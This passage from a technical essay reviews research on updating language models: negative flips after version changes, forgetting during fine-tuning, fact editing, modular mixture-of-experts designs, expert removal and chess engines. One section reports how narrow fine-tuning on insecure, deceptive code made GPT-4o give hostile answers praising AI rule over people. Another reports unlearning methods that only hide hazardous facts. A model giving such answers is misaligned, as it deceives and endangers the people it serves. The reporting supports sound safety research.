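Flips would matter less if developers could predict where they would occur. Sheng and Lu tested several possible warning signs. Some used one version alone, such as its confidence (the probability it assigned to its own answer). Others compared the two versions, such as how much the probability of an answer or the internal signals had changed. Sheng and Lu scored each sign by the chance that it would rank a random flip as riskier than a random answer that stayed correct, so guessing would score 0.5.

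No sign was best on every task. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and school mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, comparisons between versions more often added useful information, but which comparison helped varied with the update. Combining several comparisons rarely beat the best single one. The old model's low confidence predicted flips fairly well on MMLU-Pro but scored only 0.44 to 0.64 on HumanEval, so the flips were not simply the questions that had been hardest for the old model.

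These scores depend on knowing which of the old answers were right. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 with that knowledge and 0.59 to 0.63 without it, probably because confidence is also low on questions that both versions get wrong. Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest tenth of questions back to the old model. In the best of three trials, which they chose after seeing the results, this repaired 29 per cent of the flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In another, it repaired 27 per cent but lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, because the old model got some questions wrong that the new one had right.

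Most correct answers stay correct after an update, so the effect is milder than "changing anything changes everything", but developers still have to retest the whole model to find the ones that do not.

The models in that study date from 2023 to 2025, and Sheng and Lu did not let them reason at length before answering. Newer commercial models flip too. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of four model families grade how well a passage answers a search query, and compared the grades with human ones. With a simple prompt, the flip rate was 2.3 per cent for the update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash and 28 per cent for the update from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini.

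The paper describes the 28 per cent as a share of the formerly correct grades, but it must be a share of all grades. GPT-4o Mini matched the human grade 56 to 60 per cent of the time, and the update cut this by 20 to 22 points. Losing 28 per cent of the correct grades would have cut it by at most 17 points. The new model therefore misgraded nearly half of the passages that the old one had graded correctly. Human graders can disagree about borderline passages, so some of these changes may not be clear mistakes.

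With a second prompt, which divided the judgement into a list of questions, switching to GPT-5 Mini raised accuracy on both sets of queries, and the flip rate was 11.5 per cent. This suggests that GPT-5 Mini was not a worse grader in general, and that much of the damage came from a poor fit between the first prompt and the new model. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had encountered the same coupling between prompts and models.

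### Earlier work and the MUSCLE adapter

The measure comes from image recognition. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong et al., 2020) compared two image classifiers that had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3 per cent accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4 per cent of the images, so replacing one with the other would produce negative flips on about 5.2 per cent. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai et al., 2021) found the same effect in BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned for one task at a time. Changing only the random seed produced flips on 2.3 to 4.2 per cent of items in four tasks.

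Yan and colleagues reduced flips by training the new model to imitate the old one, with extra weight on the examples the old one got right. In one test this cut the flip rate from 6.4 to 2.4 per cent and left accuracy almost unchanged. Averaging the outputs of many separately trained models cut the rate to 1.7 per cent, but the combined system had about 16 times as many weights.

Apple researchers (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) adapted the imitation method to language models in *MUSCLE*. When customers retrain their adapters for a supplier's new base model, each adapter can introduce flips. *MUSCLE* trains the retrained adapter further. For each token, it pushes the adapter towards the new model's predictions if the adapter predicts that token correctly, and towards the old model's if it doesn't.

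In an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this method cut flips from 10.3 to 6.1 per cent of items on a test of everyday language understanding. Accuracy also rose from 73 to 80 per cent, so part of the reduction in flips came from fewer errors overall. The method did little when the new model was much better than the old one. In an update of Microsoft's small Phi model from version 1 to 1.5, it reduced flips on a mathematics test by only 2 per cent and lowered accuracy by three points.

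### Fine-tuning on a new task

Fine-tuning on one narrow task is a cleaner test than a version update, which changes many things at once, and it can do severe damage. In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B to sort short requests to a voice assistant into seven types. The model's score on the MATH test fell from 39.3 to zero, and its scores on two programming tests fell from 56.1 to 1.8 and from 63.8 to zero. Multiple-choice scores fell much less. Training the same model on reading comprehension lowered its mathematics and programming scores by only about four to six points.

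Very low scores like these may reflect suppressed abilities more than lost ones. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial language with known rules, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of the rules. The models soon stopped producing text with the omitted rules, but they could still interpret those rules until they had been trained for orders of magnitude longer. A model that had learned two languages behaved similarly when the team fine-tuned it on one.

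The two kinds of forgetting also depend differently on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The number of steps before suppression is inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the number before real loss is inversely proportional to its square. If a developer cuts the rate to a tenth, new behaviour takes 10 times as many steps to appear, but the underlying ability lasts for 100 times as many. Slower training therefore lets a developer change a model's behaviour more before it loses existing abilities. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) proposes lowering the rate only while the model's errors on the new material are large, because those steps are the most likely to do damage.

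Suppressed abilities should be recoverable, and Tang and colleagues recovered many of them. Without changing the fine-tuned model itself, they attached a small network, about 0.13 per cent of the model's size, that corrects its internal signals. A gate weakens the correction on prompts for the specialised task. A second network, trained on other fine-tuned models, generates the repair without any examples from the new task. In the voice-assistant case, the average over 15 general tests had dropped from 63 to 46, and the repair raised it to 56. Mathematics returned to 35.8, but the programming scores reached only 36.0 and 23.2.

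Across six models, the repair brought general scores to 93 per cent of the original average and kept over 99 per cent of the specialised skill. The 93 per cent figure probably overstates the recovery, because some repaired models beat the original on certain tests, so the extra network had added new abilities as well as restoring old ones. The repair is also a separate part with its own switch, and the specialised skill suffered when the team left the repair on for every prompt.

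Other remedies have been less dependable. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning* (Huang, Cheng and Wang, 2025) describes a method that undoes some of the changes fine-tuning made to the weights, selecting them partly by their size relative to the original weights. The paper reports that this limited forgetting to 0.25 per cent. When Tang and colleagues applied the method to the voice-assistant model, its mathematics score stayed at zero and its programming scores reached only 14.0 and 12.4.

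Preventing the damage seems to work better than repairing it. Replay, the oldest method, mixes examples of earlier tasks into the new training. Developers who fine-tune someone else's model rarely have its original training data, but in *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) showed that the model can generate a substitute. They sampled text from a model before fine-tuning it, then penalised any change in its predictions on that text while it learned the new task. A Llama model with one billion weights learned a language for describing computer chips this way, with almost no loss on tests of science and general knowledge.

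Even with replay, a model with six million weights, trained on 17,000 tokens per weight, had so little spare capacity that it could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English. Models with more spare capacity could learn Spanish and keep their English. Replay holds the model's other behaviour in place throughout training, so a developer can make a narrow change only with a training signal that covers everything else the model should still do.

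Large developers seem to manage this fairly well. Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 models before and after common kinds of further training and found mostly low to moderate forgetting, with large gains in mathematics and logic in some cases. Larger models usually forgot less. Models trained on a broad mixture of tasks did better than those trained only on code, which forgot a lot. Some of that apparent forgetting came from formatting, because the code models sometimes put their answers inside Python programs, where the marking software could miss them. Averaging the weights of the old and new models, a popular remedy, did not reliably help.

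A model that is left unchanged can also become less accurate as the world changes around it. Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, distinguish this loss from the forgetting that new training causes. It is an example of Lehman's law of continuing change, which holds that software in use becomes less satisfactory unless it is continually adapted.

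### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects that the new examples never mention. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained security flaws and no warning to the user. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were harmful or hostile, such as praise for AI ruling over people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions, fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent.

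Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. The effect did not appear after training on secure code, or after training on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a computer security class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, and it also mattered that the reply deceived the user.

Later work found the effect in other models and with other training data. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced it by fine-tuning models with as few as half a billion weights on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for a cause inside the network and found that the harmful fine-tuning had strengthened a pattern of internal activity that is normally strong when the model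 processes text about morally dubious characters. Amplifying this pattern made the model give more harmful answers, and suppressing it reduced them.

According to this explanation, training adjusts a general trait the model already has because this fits the examples more easily than learning a rule for one subject. Turner, Soligo and colleagues supported this explanation in a follow-up, *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy*. To produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to penalise changes in its behaviour on other subjects, much as Marek and colleagues did to prevent forgetting.

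This is a worry for maintenance because a team could add a coding feature, run every coding test it has, and miss the damage. But the breadth of the effect also makes it easier to reverse. The OpenAI team restored normal behaviour by fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples, which did not need to come from the subject that had caused the problem.

### Editing one fact in the weights

Locate-then-edit methods attempt the most local change, replacing a single fact. The best-known early example is ROME, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) by Meng, Bau and colleagues. It might be used, for example, to change where a model places the Space Needle.

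1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record its internal signals at every layer.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", so that it no longer answers "Seattle".
3. Put the recorded signals back one location at a time, and note where this does most to bring "Seattle" back. Meng and colleagues found that the middle layers mattered most, at the last word of the subject.
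4. Choose one of those layers and search for an output *v* that would make the model answer, say, "Paris".
5. Change the layer's weights so that the input *k* for the Space Needle produces *v*.

The last step is the calculation behind the change Δ described earlier. When the editor changes a single fact, another input *k′* receives a fixed fraction of the same correction:

fraction = (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k′*) ÷ (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*),

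where *C* summarises the inputs that the layer normally receives. An unrelated subject might have a fraction near zero. If another Seattle landmark had a fraction of 0.3, the layer's output for it would move by 30 per cent of the correction, which might be enough to relocate that landmark too.

The procedure assumes that the tracing in steps 1 to 3 finds where the model stores the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* and found that the tracing results were almost no help in predicting which layer was best to edit. They could often overwrite a fact by editing layers that the tracing had not identified. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored in a single place.

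Editing one fact also often fails to update other facts that depend on it. If a company moves its head office from Lyon to Oslo, the answers to "Which country is it based in?" and "Which currency does it pay rent in?" should change too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested editing methods on about 5,000 edits with such consequences. The methods often changed the fact itself but not its consequences. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked best, because the model could then reason from it. Ren and colleagues later found, similarly, that stored text outperformed every weight-editing method.

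Better editing methods can prevent some of the damage that edits do to the rest of a model. Some early studies found that a single ROME edit could occasionally ruin a model. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced these collapses to an inconsistency in the published code and stopped them by correcting it. Liu and colleagues' joint calculation prevented the collapse that a long series of edits can cause. But protecting the rest of the model does not ensure that an edit also updates the facts that depend on it.

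### Specialised models and ordinary software

Specialised models also have negative flips. The image classifiers and BERT models in the early studies each did one job, and some of their correct answers became wrong even when only the random seed changed. Specialised models are not always more robust to further training, either. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) reports that models built only for translation collapsed most severely when researchers fine-tuned them on 54 million sentence pairs. Their scores on some language pairs not included in the fine-tuning approached zero.

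If separate models handle refunds and coding, updating the refund model doesn't change the coding model's answers. But if both are adapters on one base model, the answers of both can change when the supplier updates that base.

Nobody seems to have measured flips in ordinary software in a way that allows a direct comparison, though programmers certainly break things that used to work. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011) examined fixes to released versions of large operating systems and found that at least 15 to 24 per cent of the fixes they sampled were faulty and affected users. These figures can't be compared with the percentages for models because they are shares of fixes rather than of test items.

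Conventional software and trained models differ most clearly when nobody intends to change anything. If a programmer recompiles the same source code with the same tools, the program should behave as it did before. When Yan and colleagues trained the same classifier twice on the same data, the two versions gave different answers for a tenth of the images. Retraining therefore causes flips of its own, so a developer who retrains a model to undo earlier damage still has to test it as a new model.

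## Experiments on models built from separable parts

If developers could retrain one part of a model without changing anything else, they would have far less to retest. Ordinary mixtures of experts have weights in separate blocks, but the blocks depend too heavily on one another to be retrained separately.

### How an ordinary mixture of experts works

Each layer of a language model has two main components. Attention combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms the list of numbers that represents each token. A mixture of experts replaces the single feed-forward network with many, called experts, and adds a small router that chooses among them.

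1. The router multiplies the token's numbers by its own weights to get a score for each expert, and turns the scores into probabilities.
2. It picks the *k* experts with the highest probabilities.
3. Only those experts run, and the layer adds up their outputs.

If *x* is the token's list of numbers, *E*ᵢ(*x*) the output of expert *i*, and *p*ᵢ its probability, then

layer output = sum of *p*ᵢ × *E*ᵢ(*x*) over the chosen experts.

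Suppose four experts get probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and *k* is 2. The output is 0.5*E*₁(*x*) + 0.3*E*₂(*x*), and the model doesn't run the other two experts. A model can therefore store many more weights than it uses for any one token. Many designs also include a shared expert that processes every token.

The word "expert" suggests a specialist in law or chemistry, but ordinary training does not aim for that. Developers train the experts, the router and the attention weights together to predict the next token. They also add a penalty for uneven use:

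penalty = *n* × (*f*₁*P*₁ + … + *f*ₙ*P*ₙ),

where *n* is the number of experts, *f*ᵢ the share of tokens that expert *i* receives, and *P*ᵢ its average probability. With four experts and one choice per token, the penalty is 1 if all the experts are equally busy and 4 if one of them gets everything. This stops experts from standing idle. But developers often calculate it over only a few documents at a time, which pushes the words of each document towards many different experts.

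*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) trained an ordinary mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts and 14 billion weights, of which it uses about one billion per token. The researchers grouped tokens by the experts that processed them, and the groups corresponded to categories such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. A medical article contains all of these, so it needs experts from across the model. When the researchers kept only the 32 experts most relevant to a subject, accuracy on that subject fell by more than 10 percentage points. That is a severe loss for a small model that scored 42 per cent on MMLU, a four-option test where guessing scores about 25 per cent.

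A larger model gave a similar result. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) tested Cohere's Command A+, which has 218 billion weights and uses 25 billion per token. The researchers fixed their predictions in advance, recorded which experts the router favoured, and switched experts off to see what they contributed. Most of the apparent modularity disappeared under these tests.

Deleting an expert also means that the router's remaining probabilities no longer add up to 1. In the example above, deleting the first expert leaves the top two survivors with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.15. The layer can use those numbers unchanged, or rescale them to 0.6 and 0.3 as if the deleted expert had never existed. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) treats this choice as a separate problem from choosing which experts to delete. Developers mostly delete experts to save memory, but anyone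 who deleted one to remove an ability would have to make the same choice.

### Training experts apart and joining them later

*FlexOlmo* (2025) introduced a mixture-of-experts model whose experts come from different data owners. Each owner trains an expert privately, alongside a frozen copy of a public model. Because all the experts learn to work with the same public model, they also work with one another to some extent without joint training. An owner who later withdraws can have their expert left out. The largest version had 37 billion weights and used 20 billion per token.

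That method suited pre-training, which mainly adds knowledge. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) extends it to the later stages of training that teach a model how to behave. The new method, BAR, starts from a finished model with seven billion weights.

1. For each subject, make a copy of the model with two experts in every layer. One, the anchor, keeps the original feed-forward weights and stays frozen. The other is new.
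2. Train the new expert. For mathematics and code, this means more pre-training on relevant text, then fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning. For tool use and safety, it means fine-tuning alone.
3. Put the anchor and all the new experts into one model. Average any shared weights, such as those for attention, that the separate training runs changed.
4. Freeze everything except the router, and train it on 5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples.

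The team tested whether one expert could be upgraded alone by replacing an older code expert with one trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning. Separately, they added reinforcement learning to the mathematics expert. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Category | Original model | BAR with the old code expert | BAR with the old mathematics expert | BAR with both new experts |
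|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 11.8 | 33.4 | 49.6 | 49.9 |
| Mathematics | 23.6 | 56.6 | 43.2 | 56.2 |
| Tool use | 25.3 | 45.9 | 45.0 | 45.6 |
| Safety | 51.3 | 94.3 | 92.9 | 94.0 |
| Chat | 48.9 | 36.8 | 38.0 | 38.7 |
| Reasoning | 29.8 | 31.3 | 31.2 | 30.8 |
| Knowledge | 28.5 | 28.8 | 28.9 | 28.4 |

The new code expert raised the code score by 16.5 points, and the new mathematics expert raised the mathematics score by 13.0. No other category's score changed by more than two points. This is the best evidence so far that developers can upgrade part of a language model without obvious damage to the rest. But the team did not count negative flips, which may not show up in average scores.

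The modular model was worse at chat than the original, which the upgrade results do not show. Its chat score fell from 48.9 to 38.7, although the anchor expert was there to preserve the original abilities. Adding the first expert, mathematics, lowered the score to 43.4, and adding the second, code, lowered it to 38.5. Morrison and colleagues' claim that their method causes no degradation to existing domains is true of the subjects they added, but not of chat. Retraining the whole model also lowered the chat score, but only to 43.2.

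The experts are also not fully separate. Reinforcement learning changes the shared attention weights, and the merging step averages those changes into the layers that every expert uses. The team tried stricter separation, but the experts could not learn what they needed. The tool-use expert scored 20.3 with the layers that read and produce tokens frozen, against 46.4 when training could adjust them. The finished model also needs nearly all its experts to run together. Its mathematics score was 56.2 with all five active for each token, but with only one active it was 12.2, about half the original model's score.

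### What separate training saves

The main argument for BAR is that adding subjects to a model takes less compute. Suppose training on one subject takes one unit of compute, and a developer adds five subjects one at a time. With full retraining, the developer trains on all the subjects so far at each addition, for a total of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 units. With separate experts, the developer trains only the new one each time, for a total of 5. For *n* subjects, full retraining takes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 units and separate experts take *n*, so 20 subjects would take 210 units with full retraining and 20 with separate experts.

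The saving depends on adding the subjects at different times. A developer that waited and added all five at once would use five units of training with either method. Upgrading one subject later takes one unit with separate experts and five with full retraining. Replacing the underlying model also removes the advantage, because the developer has to retrain all of BAR's experts. The count excludes testing. A careful developer has to retest every subject after each change as long as a new expert can affect the others through the router and the shared weights.

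Full retraining produced a slightly better model, with an overall score of 50.5 against BAR's 49.1. Nearly all of that gap came from chat and code, where retraining scored 59.6 on code and BAR scored 49.9. BAR did better on safety. Full retraining also requires the original pre-training checkpoint and data. Retraining without the extra pre-training stage takes less compute, but it scored 47.8, below BAR's score. BAR takes more computing resources to run because each new expert adds weights, and using only four of the five experts lowered its overall score to 48.2.

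### Freezing everything except the new part

*MoTE* (Ali, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tests stricter separation in a video model. It adapts a small Llama model, with about one billion weights, to five tasks on instructional videos, such as recognising the current step and predicting the next one. Each layer has a separate expert for each task and a shared expert that runs for all of them. The whole request goes to one task's expert, so the model does not mix task experts from word to word.

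The team trained the model on the first task, then added the other four one at a time, updating only the new expert. Scores on earlier tasks stayed the same to the decimal place because requests for those tasks passed through the same weights as before. This design rules out negative flips on old tasks as long as requests reach the right expert.

The five separately added tasks averaged 61.0 per cent accuracy, while a version that trained all five together averaged 62.9. Separate training lowered accuracy most on predicting the next step, from 50.3 per cent to 46.2, probably because joint training had let the shared layers adapt to that task. One of the five tasks did slightly better with separate training. The separate version beat an ordinary model built on the same small Llama, which averaged 59.3 per cent, but it stores 5.3 billion weights instead of 1.2 billion.

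Each request still has to reach the right expert. Ali and colleagues match the wording of a request to a short description of each expert, so adding an expert means adding a description. Every request in their test reached the right expert, but the test had only about ten requests per task, and none were ambiguous or combined two tasks.

Freezing the main model does not stop added parts from affecting one another when several work on the same request. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) tested modules that consist of learned numbers placed in front of the user's text. The researchers trained four modules separately, for following instructions, science, code and mathematics, and added them in that order. The average score rose from 50.4 to 61.0, 61.7, 63.7 and 67.8, slightly above the average of the four modules used individually. But adding the mathematics module also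 improved science, and adding the code module temporarily made the model worse at following instructions. The weights and the earlier modules had not changed, but the modules interacted because the model read all of them at once.

### Letting the specialities emerge

BAR and the video model both require people to decide in advance what the parts are. These decisions can be wrong, as Parnas's own design error showed, and web text doesn't divide into an obvious list of subjects. EMO, the modular model that Wang and colleagues trained alongside their ordinary mixture, instead learns its groups of experts during pre-training.

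The method relies on the words of one document usually being about the same subject. It averages the router's probabilities over all the words in a document, and the experts with the highest averages become that document's pool. The router then chooses eight experts from this pool for each word. The team varied the pool's size at random during training, because a model trained with one fixed size did badly with any other. They also calculated the penalty for uneven use of experts across many documents, so that different documents would use different experts without each document being spread over all of them.

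EMO's groups of experts correspond to subjects such as health, news reporting and American politics, though nobody labelled the documents. When the team kept only the best 32 of the 128 experts for a subject, EMO's accuracy fell by about one point, compared with more than ten for the ordinary mixture-of-experts model. With 16 experts, accuracy fell by about three points for EMO and about fifteen for the ordinary model. A handful of example questions was enough to identify the experts to keep. Applying the document rule only at the end of ordinary training produced a weaker effect, so developers probably have to plan for modularity from the start.

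The whole EMO model performs almost as well as the ordinary one. It scored slightly higher on MMLU (42.8 against 42.4) and 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on the other four groups of tests. Both models have 14 billion weights and were trained on a trillion tokens.

These tests show that a subject's experts can work without the others. For maintenance, a developer must also be able to improve those experts and return them to the full model. In a preliminary trial, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a group of 32 experts by itself and then put it back. The full model improved, but it did not perform as well as the fine-tuned group did alone. Some of the gain was therefore lost when the group was returned, and preventing that loss would matter more for maintenance than saving more memory.

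### Removing an ability

The EMO paper suggests that a children's product could switch off the experts for gambling or adult content, but its experiments do not test this. Keeping the health experts and discarding the rest shows that the health experts are sufficient for answering health questions. Showing that they are necessary would require discarding only those experts and checking that the model could no longer answer health questions but kept its other abilities.

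Removal can be exact in a mathematical sense. Fanì and Ersoy (2026), in *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models*, combine finished models without any further training. They average the attention weights, keep the feed-forward networks as experts, and calculate the router's weights *W* directly:

*W* = (*A* + λ*I*)⁻¹*b*.

Here *A* summarises the signals that sample texts produce inside the model, *b* links those signals to the subjects of the texts, *I* is the identity matrix, and λ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable. *A* and *b* are sums over the samples, so a developer can subtract one subject's contribution and solve the equation again.

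Developers can also reverse the averaging of weights. Suppose three models have the values 2, 4 and 9 for one weight, which average to 5. To remove the third model, the developer calculates (3 × 5 − 9) ÷ 2 = 3, which is the average of 2 and 4, as if the third model had never been included. This works only if the developer merged the shared weights by a reversible method and kept the removed model's values. Changing the shared weights also changes the signals that go into *A* and *b*, so for an exact result the developer has to recalculate those sums for the remaining subjects. That should take little work, because 20 labelled samples worked almost as well as 820 in one test.

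Fanì and Ersoy tested models with 115 million to 9 billion weights. The models in each mixture had to share one architecture. The largest mixture reached 104 per cent of its specialists' performance on average. Mathematics raised that average considerably, because the mixture scored 130 per cent against a specialist weakened by overfitting its training data. The average on the other three subjects was about 95 per cent, and the score on following instructions was only 82 per cent.

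Even exact removal takes out only what one expert contributed. If the other experts or the original model also learned the same thing, the ability remains. For example, BAR's starting model could already do some mathematics, so deleting the mathematics expert would not be expected to remove all mathematical ability.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a way to isolate hazardous knowledge that a mixture-of-experts model has already learned. The method compares how often the router uses each expert on hazardous text and on general text, then copies the experts with the largest difference. Frequent use on hazardous text isn't enough, because the router uses some experts often on every kind of text, and copies of those would hold nothing specific. The method then weakens the original experts so that further training moves the hazardous knowledge into the copies, which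 a developer can delete.

A drop in test scores is poor evidence that a model has lost knowledge. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the facts instead of removing them. The methods altered ordinary models and did not delete experts, but anyone who removes an expert should also check whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden.

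### Is an ordinary network already modular inside?

All these designs assume that an ordinary network is tangled. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged that assumption in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Researchers had generally thought that most neurons, the individual units inside a feed-forward network, mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, roughly 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related ones, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. These figures count each neuron's positive and negative signals separately.

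Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixing to neurons that start with one idea and expand to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

Other work supports part of the claim. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that researchers could trace a model's computations using about as few neurons as they would need of the artificial features they usually extract. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92 per cent of the expert neurons' signals in a 35-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent.

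The number of neurons involved is still very large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of 2.9 per cent to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. For each token, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 38 per cent in the smallest model to 22 per cent in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neatness came from how the router sorted tokens, not from the neurons themselves.

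Maintainers may be able to understand the parts of a model without being able to fix an error by changing just one. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled. But making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons. These neurons generally represented ideas related to the fact, so people could follow how the model recalled it, but there was no single place to correct it.

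A neuron whose role is easy to describe can also contribute to several facts. In a Llama model with eight billion weights, one neuron promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A maintainer who weakened this neuron to correct an answer about the program might also damage the answer about the Gospel. DEC had a similar problem with XCON, whose rules were readable but interdependent.

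Readable neurons could still make maintenance easier by helping developers find a fault and decide what to test. Shone and Dunlap found that such neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models, and that fine-tuning tends to reuse the functions neurons acquired in pre-training. This reuse is consistent with the finding that narrow training can have broad effects, because the new behaviour relies on neurons that already serve other functions.

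### Whether the results hold for the largest models

The models with replaceable experts are small by current standards. BAR's starting model has 7 billion weights, EMO has 14 billion and the largest FlexOlmo has 37 billion. Tests on bigger models have examined ordinary networks. Command A+ turned out to be much less modular than it looked, while Cammarata reports readable neurons in models with up to trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that outsiders cannot tell whether the neuron findings apply to commercial models with unpublished designs.

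Separate experts could be more or less useful in larger models. Fully retraining a larger model takes more compute, so replacing one expert instead would save more. But larger models also tend to forget less when developers train them further, so separate experts would prevent less forgetting.

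## Experiments comparing general models with specialised models and tools

Builders can also make a system modular by giving some jobs to a separate model or an ordinary program, without dividing any network. This could make the system more accurate, cheaper to run or easier to change, but a system can have one of these advantages without the others. Researchers have tested accuracy and cost far more often than ease of change.

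### Chess engines and language models

People who want a general model to hand jobs to specialists often cite chess. In *When Smaller Models Win*, an O'Reilly article, Rosenblat (2026) recalls videos in which ChatGPT and some of its early competitors broke the rules a few moves into a normal game. A chess engine, a program that only plays chess, cannot do this because it chooses only from legal moves.

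1. It applies the rules of chess, which programmers have written into it, to list every legal move in the current position.
2. It does the same for the positions that could follow, looking many moves ahead along the most promising lines.
3. It gives each position at the end of the search a score.
4. It works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move, and plays the move that leads to the best result.

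Every candidate comes from the list in step 1, so only a programming error could produce an illegal move. A language model chooses each token from its whole vocabulary, so it can write an illegal move. It has to work out where every piece stands from the moves so far. If it gets this right for 99 per cent of its moves, its chance of finishing a 40-move game without an illegal move is 0.99^40, or about two in three.

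Current general models are very accurate on simple tasks but can't be guaranteed to get them right. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts. The best five got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and close variants of a question. Most of the wrong answers involved reading images.

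General models have become better at chess since 2023. OpenAI's o3 won a tournament for general models on Kaggle in August 2025, though some games still ended because a model failed four times to produce a legal move. Rosenblat gives no results for 2026 models, so his article is not evidence that they still play badly.

A language model specialised in chess can still play worse than a chess engine. Rosenblat trained a model with 15 million weights from scratch on a desktop computer, and it predicted a human player's next move 27 per cent of the time. This measures imitation more than strength, because the human's move may be a poor one. Hugging Face's *Play Chess Against a Reasoning LLM* lets visitors play a chess model with about 680 million weights that reasons before it moves. If the model chooses an illegal move, as it sometimes does, ordinary code plays a random legal one instead. For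 another small model on Hugging Face, code removes illegal moves before the model chooses. Against the engine Stockfish at its lowest skill setting, with a millisecond per move, that model won one game, drew 11 and lost 32. A simple filter can therefore stop any language model from making illegal moves, but it does little to improve the model's play.

Chess ratings show how large the difference in strength is. If one player's Elo rating is *d* points higher than another's, the stronger player should score

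1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

of the points, which comes to 76 per cent for a gap of 200 and 91 per cent for a gap of 400. Carlini (2026), in *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov*, ran a version of Stockfish on a 200 MHz Pentium Pro, a desktop processor from 1995, and estimated its rating at 3,300. Garry Kasparov, the world champion at the time, had just under 2,800. A good specialist can therefore be extremely cheap to run.

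Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) describes Queen, a system in which Princeton researchers connected a small language model to a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. Queen chooses moves and explains them, and is rated 2,697. The engine's network is rated 2,987 by itself. Without the network, the language model is rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. Nearly all of Queen's skill therefore comes from the network. Queen can also explain its moves, but it is rated 290 points lower than the network by itself.

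A general model could instead call a complete engine as a tool. The model would send the position and receive a move, both as text. The system would play about as well as the engine if the model called the engine on every turn and copied the position correctly. Builders could prevent both mistakes by having ordinary code keep track of the board and call the engine each turn, leaving the model to talk to the player.

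Calling the engine this way would also make it easy to replace. Chess engines share a standard text format, so a builder could install a new version of Stockfish without retraining the language model. Queen's language model learned to read signals from one network, so replacing that network would probably require retraining the language model.

### General models that overtook specialised ones

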